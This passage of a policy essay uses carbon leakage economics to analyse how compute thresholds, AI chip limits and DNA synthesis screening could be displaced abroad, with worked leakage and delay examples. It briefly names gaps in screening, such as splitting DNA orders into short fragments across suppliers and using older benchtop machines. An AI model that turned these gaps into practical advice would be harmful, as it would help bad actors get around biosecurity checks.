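# Carbon leakage and border adjustment as a guide to AI input controls adopted by only some countries

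## What carbon leakage is, and which AI inputs are controlled

Carbon leakage is a rise in greenhouse gas emissions that a climate policy causes outside the countries that adopted it. It occurs because no government can price carbon for the whole world. When one group of countries makes emitting expensive, factories elsewhere may make some of the steel, cement or fertiliser that factories in those countries would have made. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted.

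Carbon leakage is a case of displacement, in which a controlled activity moves to places without the control. Any control that stops at a border can cause it. Governments have begun to adopt two such controls partly with advanced AI in mind, one on the computing power developers use to train AI models and the other on made-to-order DNA, which someone would need to build a dangerous biological design. Carbon policy is a sensible place to look for guidance because it has a longer record than either, and the EU now runs a border charge against leakage.

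### A price on carbon

A carbon price makes emitters pay for each tonne they release. A government can set the price directly through a tax, or limit total emissions and let a market set the price. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) takes the second approach. The EU caps the total emissions of the plants in the scheme, lowers the cap over time, and issues one-tonne allowances up to the cap. Each year, a firm must hand in one allowance for each tonne it emitted. It can buy allowances at auction or from other firms and sell any it does not need.

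A hypothetical steel plant makes 1 million tonnes of steel a year and emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, so it needs 2 million allowances. The authorities give it 1.5 million for free, a practice known as free allocation. It buys the other 500,000 at €80 each, which costs €40 million, or €40 per tonne of steel. If new equipment could cut the plant's emissions by 300,000 tonnes at €50 per tonne, the plant would install it, spending €15 million to avoid buying €24 million of allowances. If a cut would cost €100 per tonne, the plant would buy allowances instead, and another firm with a cheaper option would make the cut. Free allowances lower the plant's bill, but they don't change which cuts are worth making, as long as the plant can sell any allowances it doesn't use.

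If the plant lost its free allowances, it would pay €160 million, or €160 per tonne of steel, while a mill in a country without a carbon price would pay nothing. The fear is that buyers would then switch to the foreign mill. Suppose the EU tightens its emissions cap by 200,000 tonnes, and the only response is that builders move orders for 100,000 tonnes of steel to that mill. If it emits as much per tonne of steel as the European plant, its emissions rise by the same 200,000 tonnes. The leakage rate, which is the rise abroad as a percentage of the cut at home, is then 100%, and global emissions don't fall. If the foreign mill emits more per tonne, global emissions rise. How often this happens is an empirical question, and steelmakers have an interest in predicting high leakage because such predictions help them keep their free allowances.

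The alternative to free allowances is a charge at the border, which makes importers pay the carbon cost that domestic producers pay. In the example, it would add €160 to each imported tonne of steel, and the foreign mill would lose the advantage it gained from paying no carbon price. The EU's version is the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). According to the European Commission's page *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, the full rules have applied since 1 January 2026 to imports of certain goods in six sectors (cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen). Importers must buy and hand in certificates that match the emissions embedded in their imports, at a price that follows the EU ETS auctions. They don't have to buy any during 2026, because Regulation (EU) 2025/2083 postponed the first sale of certificates to February 2027. A border charge requires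 a good that crosses a border and a usable estimate of the emissions from producing it. Both requirements are hard to meet with an AI model, which a developer can offer to foreign users over the internet.

### Computing power for AI

Developers train the most advanced AI models on AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic these models need. The chips sit in data centres that hold tens of thousands of them. Few developers can afford to build on that scale, so many rent capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators could work through these companies, because a handful of them, which it calls compute providers, supply nearly everyone who could train a frontier model. The paper argues that providers could probably tell from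 the billing records and basic technical data they already hold whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power the job has used. Without access to the customer's code, they could not tell what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations, it takes. A training-compute threshold is a number of operations above which some legal consequence follows. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second would reach the EU's figure in about twelve days and California's in just under four months.

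The threshold is only a proxy for harm, which strains the comparison with carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide is itself the harm that carbon policy aims to prevent, but 10^26 training operations might produce a dangerous model or a harmless one. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) set no numerical threshold and define frontier AI by what it can do, because they say the frontier keeps moving. They also note that models have improved markedly by using more computing power while answering a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

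A compute control is a legal limit, licence or reporting duty tied to this computing power. Compute controls can take three different forms, and we should not expect them to displace activity in the same way.

Duties on developers leave the training run legal but attach obligations to it. The developer may have to notify an authority, assess the model's risks, report serious incidents or, under the strictest rules, obtain a licence first. The EU and California rules impose duties of this kind. Compute providers can also have such duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Of the three forms, this one is closest to a carbon price, because it mostly adds cost and delay, and a firm can pay and continue training.

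A cap or ban forbids training runs above a given size. Developers cannot buy allowances to exceed the limit, so one who wants a larger run must give it up or do it in another country. This could create a far stronger incentive to move than any reporting duty does. The EU and California thresholds, by contrast, trigger duties but let developers train models of any size.

Limits on chip supply act earlier, by determining who may obtain accelerators. American export rules on advanced AI chips are the best-known case. Because the restricted buyers are already abroad, the main concern is that they will find other chips or rent the restricted ones in a third country, and domestic firms leaving is a smaller concern.

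Heim and colleagues say their scheme needs many countries to adopt it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with looser oversight. They present this as a reasonable expectation and do not estimate how much work would move.

### Synthetic DNA

DNA synthesis providers make DNA to order. A customer submits a sequence of bases, the letters of the genetic code, and the company ships the finished molecule. Biologists order DNA constantly, and nearly all of their orders are harmless. Some manufacturers also sell benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory, where no outside company handles the order.

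An AI model may help someone design a pathogen, but the design stays a file until somebody makes the molecule. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes synthesis providers as one of the few chokepoints between the design and the molecule. It also reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking the United States to make screening compulsory.

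In synthesis screening, the provider compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Sequences of concern are those that should raise an alarm. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the US federal office for health emergencies, summarises the government's guidance, which recommends that sellers and buyers verify every recipient of such sequences and keep records of each transfer, and that makers of benchtop synthesis machines build in similar checks.

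*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations took the first steps against misuse after scientists synthesised poliovirus chemically in 2002, and that by the mid-2000s they had written screening software that gene synthesis companies could choose to use. Many large companies do. A provider that declines saves money and may gain customers who want to avoid screening. This is the steel problem on a smaller scale, but it can occur within a single country.

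### Who has adopted what

For compute, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent survey of countries outside the United States and China. It covers the laws, guidance and strategies of nineteen countries and the EU as of 30 July 2026, focusing on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The prohibitions applied to uses of AI nearly four times as often as to capabilities.

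So binding duties that start at a training-compute threshold exist in at least the EU's 27 member states and California. They may exist elsewhere too, since Schwab and colleagues left American and Chinese law out of their sample. The US federal government has only made a request of developers. According to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, an order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to give the government voluntary access to their models.

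None of the twenty jurisdictions on this map is home to a developer that has trained a model above California's 10^26 threshold. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada come nearest, but on outside estimates both fall short. The EU had a large steel industry to lose when it put a price on carbon, but it had almost no frontier training to lose when it imposed obligations on frontier AI. Its AI rules matter chiefly because American and Chinese developers want European customers. A country in that position has less reason to fear that AI activity will leave than that developers will ignore it.

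For synthetic DNA, by contrast, the country with the newest binding rule has a domestic industry. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced a 2024 framework with a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more bases with software that a federal standards agency has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October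 2027.

The policy does not bind companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money, and a supplier that serves only those buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Displacement could therefore begin inside the United States, before anyone places an order abroad. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, adds two objections from American biosecurity researchers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that a buyer could order many fragments shorter than 50 bases from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many that laboratories already own.

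Other governments are further behind. In its proposal for a Biotech Act, the European Commission criticizes "divergent or absent national rules" on screening products such as the DNA of dangerous pathogens. The Act would impose screening and reporting duties across the EU, but it was still a proposal in April (European Parliamentary Research Service 2026). Britain has had guidance since 2024 and is considering a law, The Straits Times reported in August. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) lists New Zealand among the places with their own initiatives. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. We can't infer much about their share of orders from this figure, but it shows that a buyer turned away by an American supplier could try elsewhere.

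A bill before the US Senate from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar is closer to the border charge. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require screening by every provider that sells to American customers, including foreign companies. Hopkins thinks such rules may spread screening worldwide without a treaty, since suppliers want access to the American market. The rules would not cover orders that foreign buyers place with foreign suppliers.

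For both inputs, an analyst has to ask how much of the controlled activity will move if only some countries adopt a control, and whether a border measure can stop it from moving. With steel, preventing only some of the leakage still helps, because a leakage rate of 30% leaves 70% of the benefit. It is much less clear that stopping 70% of dangerous DNA orders brings 70% of the benefit of stopping them all, because a buyer refused by one company can try another.

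## Choosing a measure of displacement

The usual measure of carbon leakage is the leakage rate, the rise in emissions abroad as a percentage of the cut at home. If a carbon price cuts emissions at home by 100 tonnes and causes a rise of 14 tonnes abroad, the rate is 14%, and global emissions fall by 86 tonnes.

Both figures are measured against what would have happened without the policy, not against last year's level. Suppose a country emitted 1,000 tonnes last year, would have emitted 1,050 this year, and emits 950 because of the carbon price. The cut is 100 tonnes. An analyst who compared the two years would find a cut of only 50 tonnes, and would calculate a leakage rate of 28% instead of 14% from the same 14 tonnes abroad.

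Economists measure leakage by the rise in foreign emissions, not by the share of production that moved, because the emissions cause the harm. Suppose steelmakers cut their emissions by 100 tonnes, 90 through better equipment and 10 by losing orders to foreign mills. If those mills emit 40% more per tonne of steel, their emissions rise by 14 tonnes. Leakage is then 14%, although lost orders account for only 10% of the cut.

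### Rates above 100% and below zero

At a leakage rate of 100%, the policy does not reduce total emissions. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives the example of a Dutch carbon price on power stations. Dutch emissions fall by 1 tonne, the Netherlands imports more electricity, and power stations in other EU countries emit 1 tonne more.

A leakage rate above 100% means that the policy increases world emissions. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, modelled energy-intensive industries as a few large firms with economies of scale and found rates of up to 130%. At that rate, a cut of 100 tonnes at home adds 30 tonnes to the world total. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the UN climate panel's review of the research, attributes his high figures to these assumptions and a third, that buyers treat steel from any country as the same product.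 It also notes that other studies consider such outcomes unlikely. An AI control could also make matters worse if a developer moved abroad to escape a duty to test its models and then trained the same model with no tests.

The leakage rate can also be negative. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) counts any rise or fall in outside emissions caused by a climate policy as leakage, and the modelled rates it collects range from about −8% to 90%. Emissions abroad can fall if foreign firms adopt cleaner technology that a carbon price encouraged. At a rate of −8%, a cut of 100 tonnes at home lowers total emissions by 108 tonnes. Screening could spread similarly if DNA suppliers outside the adopting countries took up the same software.

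The EU ETS complicates the Dutch example because it caps the combined emissions of power stations on both sides of the border. Pirlot (2024), in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, points out that leakage between members of a capped scheme can cancel one member's extra effort but can't undermine their shared target. Existing AI controls have no common cap, so if a developer moves a training run from California to a country without rules, no other developer has to train less. A DNA order that moves from one adopting country to another does little damage, because the second supplier screens it too. For both compute and DNA, the analyst should count only what moves beyond the adopting countries.

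### Which rises count

A country can import more carbon-intensive goods for many reasons unrelated to its climate policy. *Carbon Leakage, Consumption, and Trade* (Grubb, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) treats leakage as only the part of the emissions in traded goods that results from differences in climate policy. Trade deficits, clean energy, dependence on imported raw materials and a shift towards services also raise a country's net carbon imports. For example, if two countries sell each other the same amount of the same steel and one makes it with cleaner power, that country's imports contain more carbon than its exports. It counts as a net importer of emissions even if no steel production has moved abroad.

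Grubb and colleagues report that net carbon imports by the rich countries of the OECD from the rest of the world peaked in 2006 and by 2019 were back to a level last seen before 2000, mainly because traded goods had become less carbon-intensive. Anyone who mistook these imports for leakage would have to conclude that leakage began to shrink just after the EU ETS started in 2005.

National emissions totals are also a poor measure of displacement. Schroeder and Stracca's *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* notes that emissions have fallen in many advanced economies since the early 2000s and risen in many developing ones, but that it is unclear how much of this is leakage. To isolate the effect of policy, researchers compare places or periods in which policy differed. For example, Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu's *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* relates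 trade and its emissions to the strictness of each country's climate policy across 49 countries and 14 manufacturing sectors.

A new data centre in a country without rules may have been built there because electricity is cheap, and a foreign DNA company may have grown because its prices are low. China's large share of the world's synthesis providers, for instance, can't be displacement caused by the new American screening policy, which has yet to take full effect.

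### Harm that adds up and harm that does not

A leakage rate of 14% means that the policy has lost 14% of its climate benefit, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, and the harm from separate tonnes adds up. Damage may not rise in exact proportion to emissions, but one country's policy changes the world total by too little for this to matter.

Neither reason holds for DNA orders or computing power. Nearly all DNA orders are harmless, so the number that move abroad is a poor measure of danger. Computing power is only a proxy for harm, and it may be becoming a worse one. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), early regulations relied on the compute spent on pre-training, the first long phase of training a language model, but reinforcement learning, a different kind of training, has since grown in relative importance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,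 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. If one of those runs moved abroad, it could matter more than thousands of smaller ones, even if the smaller ones used more compute in total.

The other difficulty is that harm from AI may be threshold harm, meaning that most of the damage occurs once a single actor succeeds. A pandemic is the clearest case, since a second release of the same pathogen would add little to the damage from the first. Harm from carbon is additive, because each further unit contributes its own share.

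This affects whether stopping 70% of dangerous DNA orders would bring 70% of the benefit of stopping them all. Suppose ten groups each place one dangerous order, and screening permanently stops seven of them. The table gives illustrative figures for the chance that at least one order leads to a catastrophe, under three assumptions about how likely each order is to do so.

| Chance that one order leads to catastrophe | Overall risk with ten orders | Overall risk with three orders | Share of risk removed |
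|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 3.0% | 69% |
| 10% | 65% | 27% | 58% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 87.5% | 12% |

If screening stops seven of ten orders and each order is very unlikely to succeed, it removes almost 70% of the risk, because the total risk is close to the sum of the individual risks. If each order has an even chance of succeeding, the remaining three are nearly as dangerous as the original ten. The value of partial screening therefore depends partly on how capable the remaining buyers are, and better AI tools might raise that capability.

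The calculation assumes that the groups act independently. If one group sends the same order to ten suppliers and seven refuse, the refusals only cause some delay, because the group needs only one delivery. An analyst should therefore count buyers who eventually obtain the DNA, not orders.

### Weighting by harm

The harm-weighted rate is the harm that the displaced activity can do, divided by the harm that all the activity driven out of the adopting countries could have done. The term is not standard in climate economics, but climate economists do something similar when they count the carbon emitted in making steel rather than the tonnes of steel.

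Suppose a screening law drives away 20,000 ordinary DNA orders and 10 dangerous ones. Customers move 5,000 of the ordinary orders and 9 of the dangerous ones to foreign suppliers that do not screen, and never place the rest. The displacement rate is about 25% by volume (5,009 of 20,010 orders) but 90% among dangerous orders. If ordinary orders do no harm, the harm-weighted rate is also 90%, and reporting 25% would make a failing policy look fairly successful.

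There is good reason to expect such a gap. A university laboratory that dislikes the paperwork can still complete it, so only some laboratories will look for a foreign supplier. A buyer who plans to cause harm may be unable to pass the check at all, and must then look elsewhere or give up. A carbon price has no equivalent effect, since any steelmaker can stay where it is and pay.

The weights are harder to choose than in climate policy, where physics determines them. An analyst might give ordinary orders a small weight because the screeners may have misjudged a few of them. If a dangerous order counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the harm-weighted rate in the example is 47%. If it counts 10,000 times as much, the rate is 79%. The count of dangerous orders is also uncertain, and so small that one order more or less among the ten changes the dangerous-order rate by ten percentage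 points. Suppliers that don't screen will not know which of their orders were dangerous. Any published figure will be a judgement about who the buyers are and who would sell to them, so it should come with a range.

The 25% is still worth calculating because it measures how much business domestic suppliers lose to foreign ones. The 15,000 orders that customers never place represent research that the law has prevented. Both losses will affect the politics of the law, even if they have little to do with safety.

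### The time a control buys

A control that fails to stop an activity can still delay it. The delay is how much later an actor reaches a given point elsewhere than it would have without the control. Delay matters little for carbon, because a tonne emitted a year late still warms the planet for centuries. It may matter a great deal for a dangerous capability if governments use the time to extend screening, build up vaccine capacity or test safeguards.

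A developer with 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example needs about 116 days for a run of 10^26 operations. Suppose a ban stops this run, and the developer starts again the same day in another country, where it can rent only 2,500 chips. The run now takes about 463 days. The displacement rate is 100%, but the ban has delayed the model by more than eleven months. In practice, the time needed to find the chips would lengthen the delay, while better training methods would shorten it. If the developer found a way to train an equally capable model with half the operations, the foreign run would take about 231 days, and the delay would shrink to less than four months.

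Threshold harm depends on when the first developer reaches the threshold, not on the average delay. If a control delays nine developers by two years and a tenth by a month, it has delayed the harm by a month. Even a longer delay has no value unless the government uses the time. Otherwise the control only postpones the same risk, and a less careful developer may be the first to reach the threshold.

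### Christoph's compute permits

The most direct attempt to apply carbon policy to AI uses a measure of volume. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Joel Christoph, 2026) proposes tradable permits for computing power. Christoph argues that compute suits regulation because cloud companies already meter and bill it, so inspectors can verify it much as they can measure emissions at a smokestack. Judging what a model can do is more subjective.

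Under his scheme, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and caps the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers must hold tradable permits for the compute they use. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings set a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs. Random audits and rising penalties enforce the rules. The regulator auctions the permits, and the proceeds can pay for auditing and evaluation in countries that lack the capacity.

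Christoph warns against taking the analogy too far. "Compute is not harm," he writes, and he sees the permits as one layer alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular uses. He also expects it to be hard to define high-stakes runs, stop developers from splitting a run into pieces below the threshold, and keep the monitoring from becoming government surveillance of private research. He still thinks an imperfect price is better than none.

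His multiplier is a sensible form of harm weighting, because without it trading would send permits to whoever pays most, however careless. But he doesn't discuss developers who leave the scheme, and the multiplier could give the riskiest ones the strongest reason to go. Suppose permits for 10^26 operations cost $100 million before weighting. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would save $80 million by training in a country outside the scheme, and a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would save $150 million. The harm-weighted rate would then probably exceed the volume rate.

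A cap that covered every country with the necessary chips would avoid this. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries agree to limit their total production of computing hardware and robots, then auction tradable permits to build them. Moving a project between members would not raise the total, as with power stations under the EU ETS. Such a cap would require a much broader agreement than any government has yet reached on AI.

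### Matching the measure to the control

The choice of measure depends on how much of the harm would return if half of the controlled activity reappeared outside the adopting countries. If about half would return, the leakage rate or its equivalent by volume is suitable. If the amount depends on which half of the activity reappears, the harm-weighted rate is the better measure. If a single successful actor would bring back most of the harm, the main measure is the delay until the first one succeeds, and the harm-weighted rate helps in judging how many will try.

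Chip limits need a measure that combines quantity and time. Chips of the same model are interchangeable, so counting those that reach restricted buyers is meaningful, but the count matters mainly because it determines how soon a buyer can complete a large training run.

| Control | Measure to use first | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | Leakage rate | Tonnes of emissions |
| Reporting and assessment duties on AI developers | Harm-weighted rate | Large training runs that escape the duties, weighted by the risk each poses |
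| Cap or ban on large training runs | Delay | Time until the first run above the limit elsewhere |
| Limits on chip supply | Delay | Time a restricted buyer needs to complete a large run, given the chips it can still obtain |
| Synthesis screening | Harm-weighted rate, then delay | Dangerous buyers who obtain the DNA from another supplier, and how long it takes them |

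## Tracing the routes by which activity moves abroad

A leakage rate of 14% can arise in different ways. Builders may have switched to foreign steel, a steelmaker may have built its newest furnace abroad, or power stations on another continent may be burning more coal because it became cheaper when the adopting countries bought less. A border charge on steel can bring back the builders' orders but can't stop the extra coal burning, so an analyst needs to know how the leakage happened as well as its rate.

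Economists call these routes channels and classify them in different ways. Chen and colleagues group lost sales and relocated investment into one competitiveness channel, and add channels for energy prices, the spread of technology, changes in income, and gaps in domestic policy. Investment is worth separating from sales because it moves more slowly, is harder to reverse, and works very differently for AI.

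### Sales lost to foreign producers

A mill that raises its prices to cover a carbon price loses some customers to foreign mills. If it absorbs the carbon price instead, it earns less on every tonne and may give up its least profitable orders. Foreign mills with spare capacity can fill those orders within months, without building anything.

The size of the shift depends on the carbon cost relative to the price of steel and on how willing buyers are to switch to imported steel. Modellers express this willingness as an Armington elasticity, the percentage change in the ratio of imported to domestic goods when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 4 and domestic steel becomes 5% more expensive relative to imports, the ratio of imported to domestic steel rises by about 20%. In a 2004 review summarised by the IPCC, Sijm and colleagues concluded that transport costs, local market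 conditions, product variety and incomplete information favour local producers, so substantial leakage was unlikely in practice.

For compute, the seller is an AI developer and the buyer is a business that pays to use its model. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a model and another $5 million on the assessments that a new law requires, raising its costs by 1%. The steel plant in the earlier example, without free allowances, would pay €160 per tonne of steel, a quarter of the price if steel sells for €640. A 1% cost difference will not drive many customers away, but a three-month delay might if a foreign rival already sells a similar model, because customers can switch over the internet without any shipping.

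Losing an AI sale to a foreign rival also does less harm than losing a steel order. Foreign mills have to make the extra steel, which causes more emissions. The foreign AI model already exists when the customer switches, so the risk grows mainly if the extra revenue helps the rival pay for a larger training run.

Competent suppliers of synthetic DNA who receive the same sequence ship the same molecule, and shipping costs little. Ordinary customers who compare suppliers on price and delivery time could therefore switch more easily than steel buyers can. But an Armington elasticity doesn't help predict what a buyer will do after a supplier refuses the order. That buyer must find another supplier or go without, so a price difference of a few per cent hardly matters.

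### Investment placed abroad

A steelmaker rarely closes a working furnace because of a carbon price if sales still cover the running costs. It decides where to invest when the furnace needs rebuilding or it wants more capacity, comparing decades of expected carbon costs at home with none abroad. Because the decision depends on the expected carbon price, investment can move before the price has risen very far. Once the foreign plant exists, it will probably keep producing even if the home country later softens the policy or adds a border charge.

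Chen and colleagues point out that many simulations assume capital cannot move between countries, although studies of working carbon markets have found more evidence of relocated investment than of lost trade. If those studies are right, the simulations underestimate leakage through relocated investment.

The obvious counterpart for compute is a data centre, whose location also depends on electricity and other factors. But a developer can instead rent chips that a cloud company has already installed abroad, train there for a few months, and bring the finished model home as a file. A steelmaker that moves abroad has to ship its steel back across the border, where customs officers can see it. For AI, then, cloud companies and governments that want the business may make the slow investment, and developers can follow it quickly.

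Whether developers gain anything by moving training abroad depends on which activity the law regulates. A reporting duty on training runs inside a country gives them some reason to train elsewhere. A duty on anyone who sells a model in that country applies wherever the model was trained, so developers can avoid it only by not selling there.

In synthesis, the main investment to monitor is the benchtop machine, because a laboratory that buys one may need no outside supplier for years. A synthesis company could also open a plant in a country that does not require screening. If it did so without certification, it would lose federally funded laboratories as customers under the new American policy, and for a large supplier that loss would probably exceed the cost of screening.

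### Cheaper fuel for everyone else

When the adopting countries burn less coal and oil, their world price falls, and consumers elsewhere burn more. This can happen without any firm relocating, and the extra emissions may come from cars and home heating in countries that export nothing to the adopters.

A simple market shows how much fuel use reappears in this way. Suppose the world uses a quantity Q of one fuel, which trades at a single price, and the adopting countries cut their use by an amount C. The price falls by a small fraction p until purchases match production again. Three numbers determine the result:

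- sF, the share of world use that belongs to the non-adopters
- eF, the percentage by which non-adopters raise their use when the price falls by 1%
- eS, the percentage by which producers cut output when the price falls by 1%

Producers cut output by eS·p·Q, and non-adopters use an extra eF·p·sF·Q. Between them, these two changes must absorb the whole cut:

C = eS·p·Q + sF·eF·p·Q

The share of the cut that reappears abroad is the non-adopters' extra use divided by C. The price change and the quantity cancel, which leaves:

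L = sF·eF / (eS + sF·eF)

If producers respond strongly to the price, eS is large and most of the cut becomes a fall in production. If they do not respond at all, eS is zero and L is 100%. *Fossil Fuel Supply, Leakage and the Effectiveness of Border Measures* (Boeters and Bollen, 2012) likewise finds that if fossil fuel output is fixed, the price falls until the world burns as much as before.

L cannot exceed 100% in this market because it has only one fuel. With several fuels, total emissions can rise. Chen and colleagues cite work by Daubanes and colleagues on American power stations that replaced coal with gas. The estimated leakage rate was 42%, but the United States also exported more coal and the world extracted more gas, which could push total leakage above 100%.

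### The same calculation for AI chips

AI chips trade internationally and developers everywhere want them, so a cap on large training runs could also move activity abroad by lowering chip prices. In a hypothetical example, the world buys 1 million AI chips a year, 600,000 in the adopting countries and 400,000 elsewhere, so the non-adopters' share, sF, is 0.4. Non-adopters buy 0.8% more chips when the price falls by 1%. A cap leads developers in the adopting countries to buy 52,000 fewer chips.

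| Supply elasticity (eS) | Fall in chip price | Fall in world output | Extra chips bought by non-adopters | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 39,400 | 12,600 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 20,000 | 32,000 | 62% |
| 0 | 16% | 0 | 52,000 | 100% |

So the answer depends heavily on eS, for which there is no good estimate. Recent shortages of AI chips and the high-bandwidth memory they use suggest that it is low in the short run. If buyers are waiting for deliveries while prices rise, the factories must be close to full capacity, and a slight drop in orders would shorten the queue without reducing output. Most of the cost of a chip factory is also sunk by the time it opens, so the owner has good reason to keep it running when prices fall slightly.

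The memory shortage could also mean that eS is higher. Memory makers can use much of the same equipment to make memory for phones and ordinary computers. If that memory is scarce too, a fall in AI orders would lead them to switch capacity to it, and the output of AI chips would drop. Over several years eS should be higher in any case, because a lower price discourages new factories. A reasonable guess is between 0 and 0.2 for the first year or two and somewhere near 1 later, but an analyst should show results for the whole range.

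The timing of leakage matters because a control on AI may be worth having mainly for the delay. Leakage through chip prices would be worst just after the cap takes effect, when the adopting countries most want to keep others from catching up. In the longer run, leakage would be less of a problem for chips than for oil, because oil left in the ground can be sold later, whereas a chip factory cannot recover the time it stood idle.

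L alone is not enough to estimate risk. The formula covers only chips that move because the price has changed, so it leaves out developers who move training runs abroad, customers who rent foreign chips, and smuggling. It also assumes many competing sellers, but a few companies dominate the market for AI chips and might cut output instead of lowering their prices. C is the fall in chip purchases, which could be much smaller than the fall in large training runs, because a developer barred from training a larger model can still use its chips to serve customers or to train several smaller models.

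It also matters who buys the extra chips, which L does not measure. In the middle row of the table, non-adopters buy 32,000 more. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations per second, one developer holding all of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 36 days, whereas if a thousand companies held 32 chips each, any one of them would need 99 years.

Legal duties on developers might even raise the price of chips for everyone else. A law that requires extensive testing adds to the demand for computing power, and if developers do not train less in response, the price rises slightly.

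When export controls bar chip sales to certain buyers, exporters sell more to permitted buyers at lower prices, which does not undermine the controls. In the restricted countries, prices rise, which rewards smugglers and local chipmakers. The analyst should then ask how quickly those chipmakers can expand.

The fuel-price route has almost no counterpart in synthetic DNA. Screening removes a small fraction of orders, too few to make the chemicals or machines noticeably cheaper abroad. Even if prices did fall, someone who needs one dangerous sequence would not order more of it.

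Producers can also respond before a policy begins. Owners of oil and coal who expect strict climate policy might extract faster, an effect known as the green paradox. *Verlagerung von CO2-Emissionen durch EU-Klimapolitik?* (Fadinger, Gerster and colleagues, 2026), a German review of research on EU policy, reports hardly any evidence for it. Companies have more often responded by investing less in fossil fuels. This is only partly reassuring for AI inputs, because the early rush would come from buyers. A company can stock up on chips before a limit takes effect, and a laboratory can buy an older benchtop machine before the American screening policy applies in full.

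### Technology that spreads

When a carbon price leads firms to develop cleaner steelmaking, foreign mills may adopt it too, and leakage can become negative. This takes a long time, because someone has to invent the method, prove it at scale and sell it abroad. Chen and colleagues found no measurements of this effect in the carbon market studies they reviewed, and they suggest the delay as a reason. The lack of measurements is a reason to treat many leakage estimates as incomplete, but it does not show that the effect is small.

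For AI, the direction of the effect depends on the control. Duties to test models should encourage developers to produce better tests, which developers abroad may adopt if the tests are free and customers ask for the results. A cap on training compute may instead encourage inventions that weaken the cap, unlike a carbon price, which encourages inventions that reduce the harm wherever people use them. The cap rewards developers for getting more capability out of each operation, and once they publish such a method, or an employee takes it to another company, powerful models become cheaper to train in countries without a cap.

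Screening software is closer to clean steel. Once a developer has written a good program and built the database of dangerous sequences, other suppliers can use them at little extra cost. If American demand for certified suppliers pays for better software, suppliers in countries without a rule may adopt it too, particularly if their customers or insurers start to expect it. But free software does not make a supplier refuse an order, and the suppliers most attractive to a dangerous buyer are the least likely to install it.

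Two further routes are less well established. Climate policy can change incomes and therefore what people buy, but Chen and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether this raises or lowers emissions elsewhere. Activity can also move to exempt firms inside the same country. Chen and colleagues cite models in which a size threshold shifts production towards smaller plants that pollute more. A compute threshold has the same weakness if developers can reach a similar capability with a training run just below it.

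### What the simulations predict

Ex-ante studies use simulations to try to predict leakage before a policy starts. Most use a computable general equilibrium model, which represents the world economy as industries and consumers in different regions whose purchases and sales must balance. The modeller calibrates it to reproduce a real year, then adds a carbon price in some regions and lets all prices adjust. Comparing the results with and without the carbon price gives the rise in emissions abroad and the cut at home. Partial equilibrium models cover a single industry, such as cement, in more detail and hold the rest of the economy fixed.

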